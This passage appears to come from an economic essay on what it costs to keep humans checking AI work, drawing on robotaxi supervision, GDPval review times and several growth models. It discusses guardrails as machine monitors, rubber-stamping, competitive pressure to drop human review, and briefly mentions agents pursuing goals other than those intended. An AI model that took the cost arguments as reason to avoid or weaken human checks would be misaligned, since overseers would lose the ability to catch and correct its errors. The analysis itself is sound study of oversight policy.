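These jobs differ mainly in whether the check can wait. A radiologist can read an X-ray the next morning and a programmer can leave a pull request in a queue, so one person can check the work of many machines in a fraction of the time the work took. A safety driver has to be ready the moment something goes wrong, so she can't check a trip afterwards or watch two cars at once.

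Robotaxi companies avoided needing a person to watch each car by building cars that can stop safely. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. A vehicle can then wait a few seconds for an answer, so one remote worker can serve many vehicles instead of watching one. Being able to stop safely is worth most of a driver's wage. An AI office agent has a similar option if it can save payments as drafts, so that a person can approve fifty in a row.

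Reducing the human labor in supervision also requires the system to identify the cases that need a person. MASAI's software sorted the examinations, and nine in ten needed only one reading. A Waymo requests help when its software classifies a scene as ambiguous. Both arrangements miss errors that the system doesn't flag, such as a car driving into floodwater. Checking a random sample would eventually reveal such errors, but in driving that would be too late to protect the passenger.

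Fast feedback lets a firm learn sooner whether it can stop checking, though it doesn't make each check shorter. A failed test shows up within minutes and a faulty merge perhaps within days, but an interval cancer can take until the next screening to appear. The MASAI trial therefore needed more than 100,000 women and years of follow-up to settle the kind of question a software company could answer in a month.

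According to Understanding Robots, people drive tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even a hundred flawless rides are weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. If the human rate were one crash in 50,000 miles, the rule from the audit calculation would require about 150,000 miles without one. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about six hours. But miles with a safety driver are a poor substitute for unsupervised miles, because the safety driver steps in before a mistake becomes a crash, and because the car may drive differently when unsupervised.

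An office can use the AI drafts it already reviews to decide when to stop checking them. A robotaxi company most needs to know how its cars drive unsupervised, but it can learn that only after removing supervision, which is a reason to start in a small area. Texas Public Radio reported that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November.

### What companies report about earnings

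McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), published in August, surveys managers across industries about their own companies. McKinsey is a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered the survey between 4 May and 8 June, and that 36% of them worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion.

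Among those larger organisations, 40% were scaling agents (using them beyond a pilot), up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling was still rare within any one department. Across all respondents, 12% reported it in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

According to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026), eight in ten respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed at all to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, the same share as the year before.

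This pattern fits the software evidence, in which individuals produced far more code but companies released only somewhat more software. Review time could be part of the explanation, but the survey's published results can't show whether it is, because they don't separate companies that check AI's work from those that don't. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Companies may spend the saved hours on things that earn nothing extra, competition may force them to pass the gain on to customers, and agents they began to scale in 2026 have had little time to affect their accounts. The 37% is also the share of companies reporting any effect, however small, so it would stay flat even if the same companies were earning much more from AI than a year ago.

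## How much output do economic models lose if people must stay involved?

No economy has tried AI both with and without people involved in its work, so company surveys cannot show what a whole economy would lose by keeping them involved. Economists compare the two cases in models, and their estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to nearly everything. The estimates vary mostly with whether people in the model must produce the work themselves, check it, answer AI's questions or finish what it leaves undone.

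### AI that advises and AI that produces

Ide and Talamàs model firms of workers and solvers in which people differ only in how much they know. Someone with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60% of the problems that come up. Each worker spends all her time on one problem, which yields one unit of output if she or her solver can solve it. A worker's question takes up the solver's time whether or not the solver knows the answer.

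In the model, firms turn computing capacity, or compute, into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do whatever a person with that knowledge can. They can work on problems alone or with a human solver available to help, or they can act as solvers for human workers. Non-autonomous agents can only act as solvers, so they assist by giving advice while a person still works on every problem.

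Proposition 6 in the paper proves that output is strictly higher with autonomous AI. It also shows that the least knowledgeable people do best when AI only advises, while the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises.

Output is higher when AI is autonomous because no compute is wasted. The model assumes there are more agents than people have time to work with. If AI may only advise, the surplus agents sit idle and the price of compute falls to zero. If AI is autonomous, each surplus agent works on problems by itself and solves some of them.

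The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population, a question takes half of a solver's time, and AI can solve 85% of problems. The figure of ten agents per person is an extra assumption.

| | No AI | AI that only advises | Autonomous AI, ten agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | More than 9 |
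| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

When compute has no other use, AI advice is free, so competition between firms passes its whole value to the workers who take it. A worker who knows nothing can then earn 0.85, as much as the AI could have produced. Advice from an autonomous agent has a price, because the agent could have been producing instead. The same worker needs half of an agent's time, so her pay drops to 0.43.

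The most knowledgeable person can support 13 autonomous agents, which produce 13.3 units with her help and would produce 11.3 without it. She earns the difference, 2 units. When AI only advises, she earns less than she did before AI existed, because AI answers many of the questions that people used to bring to her.

When AI only advises, each problem still takes up one person's working time, so output can't exceed one unit per person, however much compute there is. Each autonomous agent adds at least 0.85 units, so the gap depends almost entirely on how many agents there are and how capable they are. With a hundred agents per person, output would be above 85 units per person, compared with at most one if AI only advises. Ide and Talamàs leave estimating the size of the gap to future research.

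They also assume that there are always more problems worth solving than people and agents can take on. Without that assumption, the gap stops growing once agents run out of useful work. In an extension where this happens, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed.

### What checking would cost in the same model

Proposition 6 does not measure the loss from supervision, because it compares assistance with all the other arrangements together, including autonomous agents that ask human solvers for help.

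The model's own numbers allow a rough estimate. Suppose an expert who can solve every problem has a hundred agents, each able to solve 85% of problems. Suppose also that reviewing one result takes half her time, the same as answering one question.

| Rule | Output per expert |
|---|---|
| AI only advises | 1 |
| The expert goes through every result | 2 |
| Agents work alone and nobody helps them | 85 |
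| Agents ask for help when stuck, as far as her time allows | 87 |

Requiring one person to review every result from a hundred agents would lose about 98% of the output. Her help adds only two units to what the agents would produce without her, because she can support just 13 of them.

This result depends on the model's assumption that a failure destroys no value. If each failure destroyed more than 5.7 units, the unhelped agents would do more harm than good, and the expert would run only the 13 agents she can support. They produce about 13 units, and a rule that she check every result would cut the output by 85%. If the agents could not tell when they were stuck, she would have to check even those 13 throughout, so the rule would not reduce output.

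If checking a result took the expert 27% of the time needed to do the work by hand, as it did for GDPval's graders, she could release 3.7 results instead of two.

The supply of checkers would also change. If AI has about as much knowledge as today's workers, its cheap labour raises the demand for solvers, and some workers become solvers. If it has as much knowledge as today's solvers, some of them return to production work. In either case, nobody with less knowledge than the AI works as a solver.

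### When people cannot afford to check

Catalini and colleagues ask which kinds of work people can afford to verify. In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of compute and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as computing capacity grows. The cost of verifying a task is

expert's wage × time until the truth emerges / expert's experience.

Verification can take milliseconds, as when a compiler reports a mistake in a program, or years, as when an investor waits to learn whether a company was worth backing. Experienced checkers can often judge the outcome before it arrives, which lowers the cost. But they also earn more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive.

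A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result if the check costs less than a budget set by the task's value. These two tests divide all work into four zones. The examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Code covered by a reliable test |
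| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A forecast of a market ten years ahead |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which young scientist to fund |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The production formula multiplies agents' labour by this share and adds human hours to get the execution of work. Execution then combines with human steering to form the economy's effective labour.

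This sum excludes unverified agents, so their work adds nothing to output even if they are perfectly aligned with human intentions. If they pursue something other than what people intended, they also use up resources that could have gone into consumption or investment, a loss the paper calls the "Trojan Horse" externality.

That is a strong assumption, and the paper's pessimism about unverified work depends on it. A market forecast that nobody could check may still be right, and a client who acts on it gains as much as if someone had checked it. If nine unchecked forecasts in ten are sound, their value depends on how large a loss the tenth causes, and Lijo makes this calculation. Catalini and colleagues also expect measured GDP to boom while hidden losses build up, yet output in their equations includes only verified work.

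Their formula can still show how much output an economy would give up if unverified work were as good as verified work. Suppose steering and execution have equal weight, capital earns a third of income, and agents do nearly all the execution. With capital, steering and the number of agents held fixed, output is then proportional to the cube root of the verifiable share.

| Verifiable share | Output, compared with an economy that could use all of its agents' work |
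|---|---|
| 4% | 34% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 93% |

The weights are illustrative, because the paper gives no values for them. If execution had a weight of 0.8, an economy with a verifiable share of 20% would reach 42% of its potential instead of 58%. With either weight, output falls by much less than the verifiable share does, because agents' labour is only one of several inputs.

### Does verification cap growth in this model?

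Catalini and colleagues' production formula implies a weaker constraint than the one they describe, in which society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value it can get from AI. The verifiable share depends on which kinds of task people can afford to check, and the formula doesn't limit how many results they have time to check. Ten times as many agents therefore do ten times as much verified work. With the weights used above, each tenfold increase in agents would raise output about 2.2-fold, with no upper limit.

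A true cap requires each result to take some minimum amount of human time. The paper argues for such a minimum, pointing out that someone who can judge one agent's output may be unable to judge the output of a hundred agents working at once, but its formula for the verifiable share does not include one.

Other conclusions also follow closely from the model's setup. The gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens because, in the model, more compute lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human verification. The paper also considers AI checkers, which get cheaper as compute grows. But it assumes that these checkers share so many blind spots with the AI they check that its goals drift away from human intentions much faster. The studies of AI judges support a milder version, in which a second reviewer still halves the number of missed errors.

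The verification cost is also odd in that a firm pays for the whole time until it is known whether the work was correct, because someone is liable for undetected errors throughout. Radiologists read mammograms every day, although a missed cancer may not appear until the next screening. The formula fits their work only if experience reduces the time counted from years to the few minutes they spend on each image.

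The explanation of why firms would use unverified work is more convincing because it relies only on ordinary self-interest. A firm that bears only part of the loss from mistakes has less reason to check for them. In the model, stricter liability makes firms willing to spend more on verification, which moves some tasks from the runaway risk zone into the safe one.

Supervision may also become harder to maintain. In the model, people gain experience by doing work or practising in simulations, and they lose it at a constant rate. If AI takes away half of that practice and simulations don't replace it, experience eventually halves and the cost of verifying every task doubles. The paper calls this the missing junior loop. It adds that checking produces corrections and labels that developers can use to train better AI, so good checkers help automate their own work. Both effects would lower the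 output of a supervised economy over time, even if the rules and the AI stayed the same.

### The last steps to full automation

Firms may not want to remove people from a task completely, in which case a rule that keeps them there would reduce output only slightly. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that the final steps to full automation are often too expensive to be worthwhile.

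One method measures the work in a task by the uncertainty someone has to resolve. A doctor choosing among eight equally likely diagnoses must in effect answer three yes-or-no questions. AI that narrows the list to two leaves her one question. If the job tolerates remaining doubt worth a fifth of a question, the whole task takes 2.8 questions' worth of work. AI has done 2 of the 2.8, which saves about 71% of her time. The method assumes that human time is proportional to the uncertainty AI leaves for people to resolve. Psychologists have found this relationship for quick choices, but it is less certain for long professional tasks.

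The saving rises steadily as AI gets more accurate, but the cost of accuracy rises more and more steeply. To measure that cost, the researchers trained image-recognition models in 80 set-ups that varied in task complexity, amount of data and model size. Their estimates imply that, for a task with ten possible answers, halving the part of the error that further training can remove takes about five times as much training, and halving it again takes 25 times the original amount.

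A hypothetical example shows how this affects a firm's decision. The firm pays $100,000 a year in wages for a task. A $2,000 system would do half of the work, and each further halving of the remaining work costs five times as much as the one before. The last column is for a thousand such firms sharing one system, and neither column includes the cost of running it.

| Cost of the system | Work left for people | Total cost, one firm | Total cost, 1,000 firms sharing |
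|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 50% | $52,000 | $50.0 million |
| $10,000 | 25% | $35,000 | $25.0 million |
| $50,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 | $12.6 million |
| $250,000 | 6.3% | $256,000 | $6.5 million |
| $1.25 million | 3.1% | $1.25 million | $4.4 million |
| $6.25 million | 1.6% | $6.25 million | $7.8 million |

A firm on its own does best by leaving a quarter of the work to people, while firms that share a system leave them about 3%. In both cases, full automation costs more than leaving that work to people, so a rule that kept people on it would not reduce output.

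Li and colleagues apply their model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 people who know those jobs. For single firms, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. If providers sell systems to the whole economy, the worthwhile share rises sharply, and firms that adopt a system typically automate the large majority of the task.

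General-purpose models resemble this shared case because their developers have already paid for most of the accuracy and spread the cost over millions of customers. The calibration covers only computer vision and relies on a survey from late 2023, though the researchers expect the same pattern for language models.

In this model, people finish the work that AI leaves undone but don't check the work it has done. This is possible only if the firm knows which cases AI has settled correctly. If AI does 75% of the work, and checking that part takes a person 27% as long as doing it by hand, the saving in human time falls from 75% to 55%. The cost of accuracy may explain why people stay in many tasks, but the model leaves out the time they would spend supervising AI.

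### Growth with no human bottleneck

The models above compare levels of output. Removing people makes the largest difference in growth models, which describe how fast output rises each year. A country cannot buy more workers the way a company buys more machines. If AI could do every job, firms could build AI workers. The added output would pay for more compute, which would add more AI workers and raise output again. If AI also did the research, better technology would speed up each round of this cycle.

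In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today, or around 30% a year. They found this plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates a loop in which investment in computing increases the share of tasks that AI can do, AI does them in place of people, and part of the extra output pays for further investment.

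Catalini and colleagues describe a model by Restrepo (2025) in which AI eventually performs every task that growth depends on. The economy then grows with compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, although total wages do not fall below their level before AI. They contrast this with Jones and Tonetti (2026), who treat production as a chain of steps that cannot replace one another. In that model, automation can produce explosive growth only if it removes every weak link.

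Catalini and colleagues argue that verification will remain the weak link, and that even if AI did 99% of the work, the last 1% of human oversight would hold the economy back. They are right that oversight would eventually limit output, but at 1% of the work it would not do so for a long time. If people still had to spend 1% of the original time on each unit of output, output per hour could rise a hundredfold, which over 20 years is growth of 26% a year.

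Whether the weak link is permanent depends on whether AI can learn to verify. If it can, verification becomes another task to automate, and Restrepo's model is the better guide. Machines can do much of the checking for some kinds of work through formal proofs and software tests, but other kinds are harder to check automatically because AI judges share errors.

### A 3.7-fold rise

Suppose AI could do all work, but a person had to check each result, and checking took 27% as long as doing the work by hand. Output per hour of human work could rise to 1 / 0.27, or about 3.7 times its present level. If the rise were spread evenly over 20 years, output per hour would grow by 6.8% a year. After that, growth from this source would stop, and everyone would spend the whole working day checking.

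| Human time per unit of output, compared with today | Highest possible output per hour | Yearly growth if it takes 20 years | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (checks take twice as long) | 1.9 times | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| 27% | 3.7 times | 6.8% | 14% |
| 13.5% (checks take half as long) | 7.4 times | 10.5% | 22% |
| 5% | 20 times | 16% | 35% |
| 1% | 100 times | 26% | 58% |

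The calculation gives a ceiling but doesn't estimate how quickly an economy would reach it. The 20-year period is an assumption, and assuming ten years instead would double the yearly rate.

Conventional projections are far below this ceiling. Growth of 2% a year, a normal rate for a rich country, raises output per hour about 1.5-fold in 20 years. The extra 1.5 percentage points a year projected by Goldman Sachs would add 16% over ten years, and Anthropic's 1.8 points would add 20%. The economy could achieve gains of that size even if people checked every result at GDPval's pace, as long as AI could do enough of the work well enough.

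Explosive growth of 30% a year would raise output 3.7-fold in five years, at which point an economy that checked everything at this pace would reach the ceiling. Growth could continue at that rate for ten years only if people spent no more than about 7% of the original time on each result. For 20 years, the limit would be about 0.5%, or two minutes for a task that takes a professional 404 minutes. Such a short check would miss most errors in a long document, so sustained growth of 30% a year would mean leaving most of AI's work unchecked or finding a very different way of checking it.

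### What the calculation leaves out

The 3.7-fold figure depends most on the assumption that AI can do all work. If AI can do only part of it, the rest takes as much human time as before. The next table assumes that the economy needs the same mix of work as today.

| Share of today's work AI can do | Highest output per hour with a 27% check | Without a check | Supervised share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
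| 30% | 1.28 times | 1.43 times | 65% |
| 50% | 1.57 times | 2 times | 57% |
| 90% | 2.9 times | 10 times | 21% |
| 99% | 3.6 times | 100 times | 3% |
| 100% | 3.7 times | No limit | Close to zero |

When AI can do half of all work, the half it can't do limits growth more than checking does, and a supervised economy keeps more than half of the possible gain. Supervision becomes the main limit only when AI can do nearly everything. Much of the disagreement between cautious forecasters and those who expect explosive growth is therefore about how much of the economy AI will reach, which also determines how much output is lost by keeping people involved. GDPval covers office tasks that end in a file, so its 27% may be wrong for the physical work that AI would also have to do.

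The calculation also assumes that anyone can check anything. In the model from Ide and Talamàs, only people who know more than the AI are useful as solvers, and they make up 15% of the population when AI can solve 85% of problems. If just that 15% could check AI's work and everyone else worked as before, output per hour would rise by only about 40%. The true figure is probably higher, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it.

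Some omissions make the ceiling too high. If people spent half an hour writing the request for each GDPval task, the ceiling would fall to 2.9-fold, or 5.5% a year over 20 years. Repairs and missed errors would lower it further. Machines, energy and raw materials would also have to keep up with a 3.7-fold rise in the results that people approve.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. Better tools could shorten each check. If they did so by 3% a year, output per hour would keep growing by about 3% a year even after everyone had become a checker. AI may also do work of a kind or quality that people could not, and a count of today's tasks leaves out that value.

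The calculation assumes that people use each result only once, like a market report or a diagnosis. But a program, a drug or a battery design needs checking once, however many people use it. If ten thousand factories adopt a design, even a month of careful review adds very little human time to each battery. New ideas are the main source of long-run growth in most economic models, and people can reuse them in the same way. An economy that checked all of its research could therefore keep raising output per hour well beyond 3.7-fold. Economists disagree about whether researchers who finished 3.7 times as many projects would raise the growth rate permanently or only for a few decades.

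## Could AI that only assists capture most of the gains?

Several economists and computer scientists argue that AI should remain a tool that people use, and some of them think this would sacrifice little economic value. Their opponents think AI that does whole jobs alone will outcompete such tools. The dispute mixes three questions: whether supervised AI could produce most of the value, whether firms would choose to keep the supervision, and whether laws could make them keep it. The answers can differ, since a firm may drop a worthwhile check if someone else bears the losses from its mistakes, and a law may keep a check in place even if it catches no errors.

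### What the advocates mean by assistance

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, and most of their examples are of AI that assists. The U.S. patent office, for instance, gives its examiners a search tool that suggests documents similar to those they have already found relevant, and the examiners still judge whether an invention is new. In an example closer to supervised delegation, a tool at the electrical company Schneider Electric drafts maintenance reports for an engineer to correct, which has reportedly halved the time a report takes.

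*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. Answering researchers' questions would be assistance. The paper also proposes using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. No person would review the actions it allows, so this is unsupervised operation with a machine check.

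The physicist Anthony Aguirre defends "Tool AI" in *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human. Under his proposal, people would stay closely involved in important decisions, and developers would have to guarantee limits on what a system can do wherever it acts alone. The proposal would therefore allow some unsupervised operation within fixed limits, alongside assistance.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are often counted among those who favor AI that only assists, but they reject a rule that a person must approve every action, because it "greatly diminishes the benefits of automation". They prefer review by exception, in which people rely on audits and monitoring and step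 in when something looks wrong.

None of these works estimates what share of the gains supervised AI could capture. Bengio and his co-authors claim it could provide "many of the benefits" of AI. Aguirre makes the strongest claim, that "we may lose surprisingly little", but he is comparing Tool AI with much more capable systems that he wants to prohibit, not with the same tools running unsupervised.

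### The case that it could

The argument that supervised AI could produce most of the value has three premises: valuable work is much quicker to check than to do, better tools can make checking quicker still, and other bottlenecks limit what extra speed is worth.

Some work is quicker to check than to do. Finding a short route through fifty cities is hard, but anyone can add up the distances of a proposed route. The difference is smaller for the office documents in GDPval, where checking took about a quarter as long as doing the work.

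Advocates of assistive AI themselves give reasons to doubt that checking its work is generally easier than doing it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be most useful where there is no single best way to do a job, such as caring for a cancer patient or writing a legal brief. Someone checking the AI's work then has no single correct answer to compare it with, and needs much the same judgement as the person who would have done the job. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that software that sorts legal requests by subject is easy to score, but that lawyers can reasonably disagree about a court filing, and automating filings would change the profession far more.

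A check can also look thorough and miss the main fault. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test records included that information, but for a new patient it would come too late to help. Reading the test results more carefully would not have exposed this problem.

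Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have a reply that doesn't depend on quick checks. They argue that a tool must be nearly flawless to replace a worker, but not to help her. A stethoscope improves a doctor's diagnosis even though it often leaves her uncertain. Where AI makes too many mistakes to work alone, assistance may capture all of its value. This is a strong argument about unreliable AI, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

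**Better tools can make AI's work quicker to check.** Bengio and his co-authors want their system to explain each conclusion and answer follow-up questions. It would also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that readers could concentrate on the doubtful ones. Aguirre suggests building large systems out of smaller parts that people can monitor, and using mathematical proofs to show, for example, that a person can always shut a program down.

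Much of this is still a plan. The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI sets out a research programme, and Aguirre acknowledges that the proofs currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises a different problem. A summary that makes an answer easy to check may leave out the answer's main drawback, so a better explanation can shorten a check by making the reader overconfident.

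Guardrails could save far more time than explanations. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. If a guardrail approved 99% of the actions and sent the rest to a person, one employee could almost keep up. The company would save this time by relying on the guardrail for the other 9,900 actions, which no person would check.

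**Other bottlenecks matter more.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because firms must build useful products with it and then reorganise around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan adds in a set of slides that most office work now runs through the internet, but that the effect on productivity has been small.

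When other steps in a project are slow, checking AI's work adds proportionally less time to the whole. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and one of those years is desk work that AI could do. Unsupervised AI would cut the project to nine years. If checking the desk work took people 27% as long as doing it, the project would take 14 weeks longer, or about 3%. Supervised AI would still save only 73% as much time as unsupervised AI, but hardly anyone would give up the check to get the drug 14 weeks sooner.

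Bottlenecks don't last forever, which weakens this premise. Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory* suggests that productivity grows slowly because existing companies use people as their basic building block, and that the gains come when someone rebuilds the company. On that explanation, the slow growth would eventually end. Factory owners did eventually rebuild. McKinsey's figures for large companies also show that adoption has sped up since 2024. The bottleneck argument therefore supports supervision much better over the next ten years than over the next forty.

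### Would new kinds of work make up the difference?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also consider automating existing tasks "somewhat overrated" and think the most important inventions let people do things they could not do before. There were no car mechanics or aircraft crews before cars and aircraft, and more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

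A small example comes from China, where food-delivery workers have to phone customers to get into their buildings. Workers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 one platform added a chatbot to its app that turned their text into speech and customers' speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and these workers went on to outperform the others, in line with their greater experience. The chatbot produced this gain by assisting couriers, who still made the deliveries themselves.

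However, machines can take over new kinds of work too. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and many of them are now candidates for automation. AI that works unsupervised may also invent products. Historical evidence shows that new work has been a large source of gains, but that evidence comes from a time when machines could not do most new work as soon as it appeared.

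The three economists' main concern is who gets the gains. An economy might have a high supervised share and still pay workers badly, or pay them well and produce less. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans complains that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading their paper. They concede something similar, that a custodial assistant they praise for supporting workers is probably much the same technology as the app Amazon uses to monitor its drivers, and that the two differ in what the employer intends.

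### The case that it could not

**Human attention caps output.** *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) illustrates this with cleaning. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in every room, while a thousand robots that clean alone can clean a thousand rooms at once. Besiroglu and Erdil also wrote the review of explosive growth described earlier. All three authors have a commercial interest in the answer because they work at Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. The company's stated aim is to automate all jobs, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*.

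The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, makes the same argument about offices. In the 1960s the U.S. State Department replaced its teletypes with faster line printers to handle more messages during a crisis, but this failed because officials still had to read the messages. In the institute's view, a company that designs its technology around people limits its gains to what those people can do, however much help they get.

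Both examples are about assistance, but supervised delegation could raise output much more. Suppose a room takes 30 minutes to clean and three minutes to inspect. A thousand rooms need about 62 cleaners a day, or about six inspectors if robots do the cleaning, so output per person rises tenfold. Inspection would then limit output, though a hotel would probably inspect only one room in twenty and rely on guests' complaints for the others. Barnett and his co-authors compare robots only with the vacuum, not with supervised robots. In the other example, the State Department needed a way to sort its messages more than it needed a faster printer.

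**Some work is too fast or too high in volume for people to check.** Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within a tiny fraction of a second. If a person accounted for half of the delay in each decision, perfecting the software could at most double the speed of the whole process, and a faster rival would take the profit. When such programs go wrong, people struggle to stop them before losses mount, as happened to the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

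Narayanan and Kapoor answer that few jobs need superhuman speed, and that where it is needed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and leave people in overall control. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading. This is a good answer about safety, but the value still comes from unsupervised operation, since nobody checks the individual trades.

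Volume is the more common problem. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents, so checking a result worth less than that loses money. A shop that translates 100,000 product pages, each worth 20 cents to it, gains $20,000 if nobody checks them. Checking each for a minute would cost $50,000, so under full supervision the shop wouldn't translate them at all. Checking one page in a hundred would cost $500 and preserve nearly all of the gain. Neither side has counted how much of the economy consists of results this small, and estimates of the supervised share that start from long professional tasks leave them out.

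**People may stop adding anything.** Gwern also argues that a person with AI will not always do better than AI alone. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of software. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and now people mainly prepare the openings.

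Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people equipped with AI can't keep up with AI alone at chess, which they think rewards fast calculation in a way that most work does not. They expect people equipped with AI to keep up elsewhere. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions their comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Machines then took over muscle work and people moved to brain work, but it isn't clear where people would move if machines took over brain work too. If people did fall behind, a person checking AI's work would introduce more errors than they caught, and removing the check would make the work better as well as faster.

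### Would firms keep the check?

Gwern, Barnett and his co-authors expect competition to remove human review. In the earlier cost estimate for a GDPval-sized report, an accepted result cost $131 with human review and $32 with an AI reviewer alone. A firm that dropped human review could charge half its rival's price and still take in twice what it spent. It would also deliver more faulty reports, 8% in that example. Whether it wins the market depends on whether buyers can spot the faulty reports and who pays when a report is wrong.

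A human check can also disappear less visibly, when the person stays but the checking lapses. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that firms required to approve every action will either end up rubber-stamping or lose to a less careful competitor. Gwern describes rubber-stamping in American drone warfare, where the Air Force had trouble finding enough pilots and operational pressure was eroding human control.

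Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think that careless companies often do worse in the market. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo deployed cautiously and now leads the industry. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence after worse safety results and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample. The example also supports careful automation rather than AI that only assists, because Waymo succeeded by being careful about when it removed the driver and earns its money from driverless cars.

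The historical cases are more convincing. American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators competed by neglecting safety because customers and workers could not easily judge it and the companies did not pay for the harm. Buyers of AI-written work often have similar trouble judging its quality. A client can see the price of a market report immediately but may need a year to learn that its forecast was wrong.

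Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest that firms may remove people even when this lowers total value. Workers whose knowledge is essential to a profitable product can bargain for a share of the profit. Suppose a product earns $100, of which the workers get $40 and the owners $60. If automation cuts earnings to $80 but the remaining workers get only $10, the owners gain $10 and the economy loses $20. Evidence that firms aim automation at such highly paid tasks supports the idea. They also blame AI developers, who depend on sales of automation software and aim to build machines that outperform people at everything. They acknowledge that there is no authoritative estimate of how AI investment divides between automation and pro-worker tools, so their view that the market neglects pro-worker tools is an informal judgement.

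Given these arguments, many firms will likely drop checks. Their decisions would be poor evidence about value, because a firm might drop a check that had become useless, but it might also do so because its customers bore the losses or because it wanted to pay its staff less.

### Could laws hold firms to it?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil think that restrictions can only delay full automation. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years. Many countries did turn away from nuclear power, but Barnett and his coauthors attribute this to coal, gas and other substitutes that were nearly as good. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and treaties have not eliminated them.

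That last argument implies that the force of a law depends on how much of AI's value supervised AI can deliver. If it delivers 90%, it is a close substitute for unsupervised AI, and a rule requiring supervision is about as easy to keep as a restriction on nuclear power. If it delivers 5%, a country that enforced the rule would quickly fall behind, and its firms would look for ways around it. The cases behind the argument also concern technologies that crossed borders. A law about hiring or medical diagnosis applies where the job applicant or patient lives, so it is harder to escape by moving the software abroad.

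Existing laws require much less than a check on every result. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them while they are running, understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output and stop them. Only remote identification, for example by face, generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the Act allows exceptions for police and border control. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

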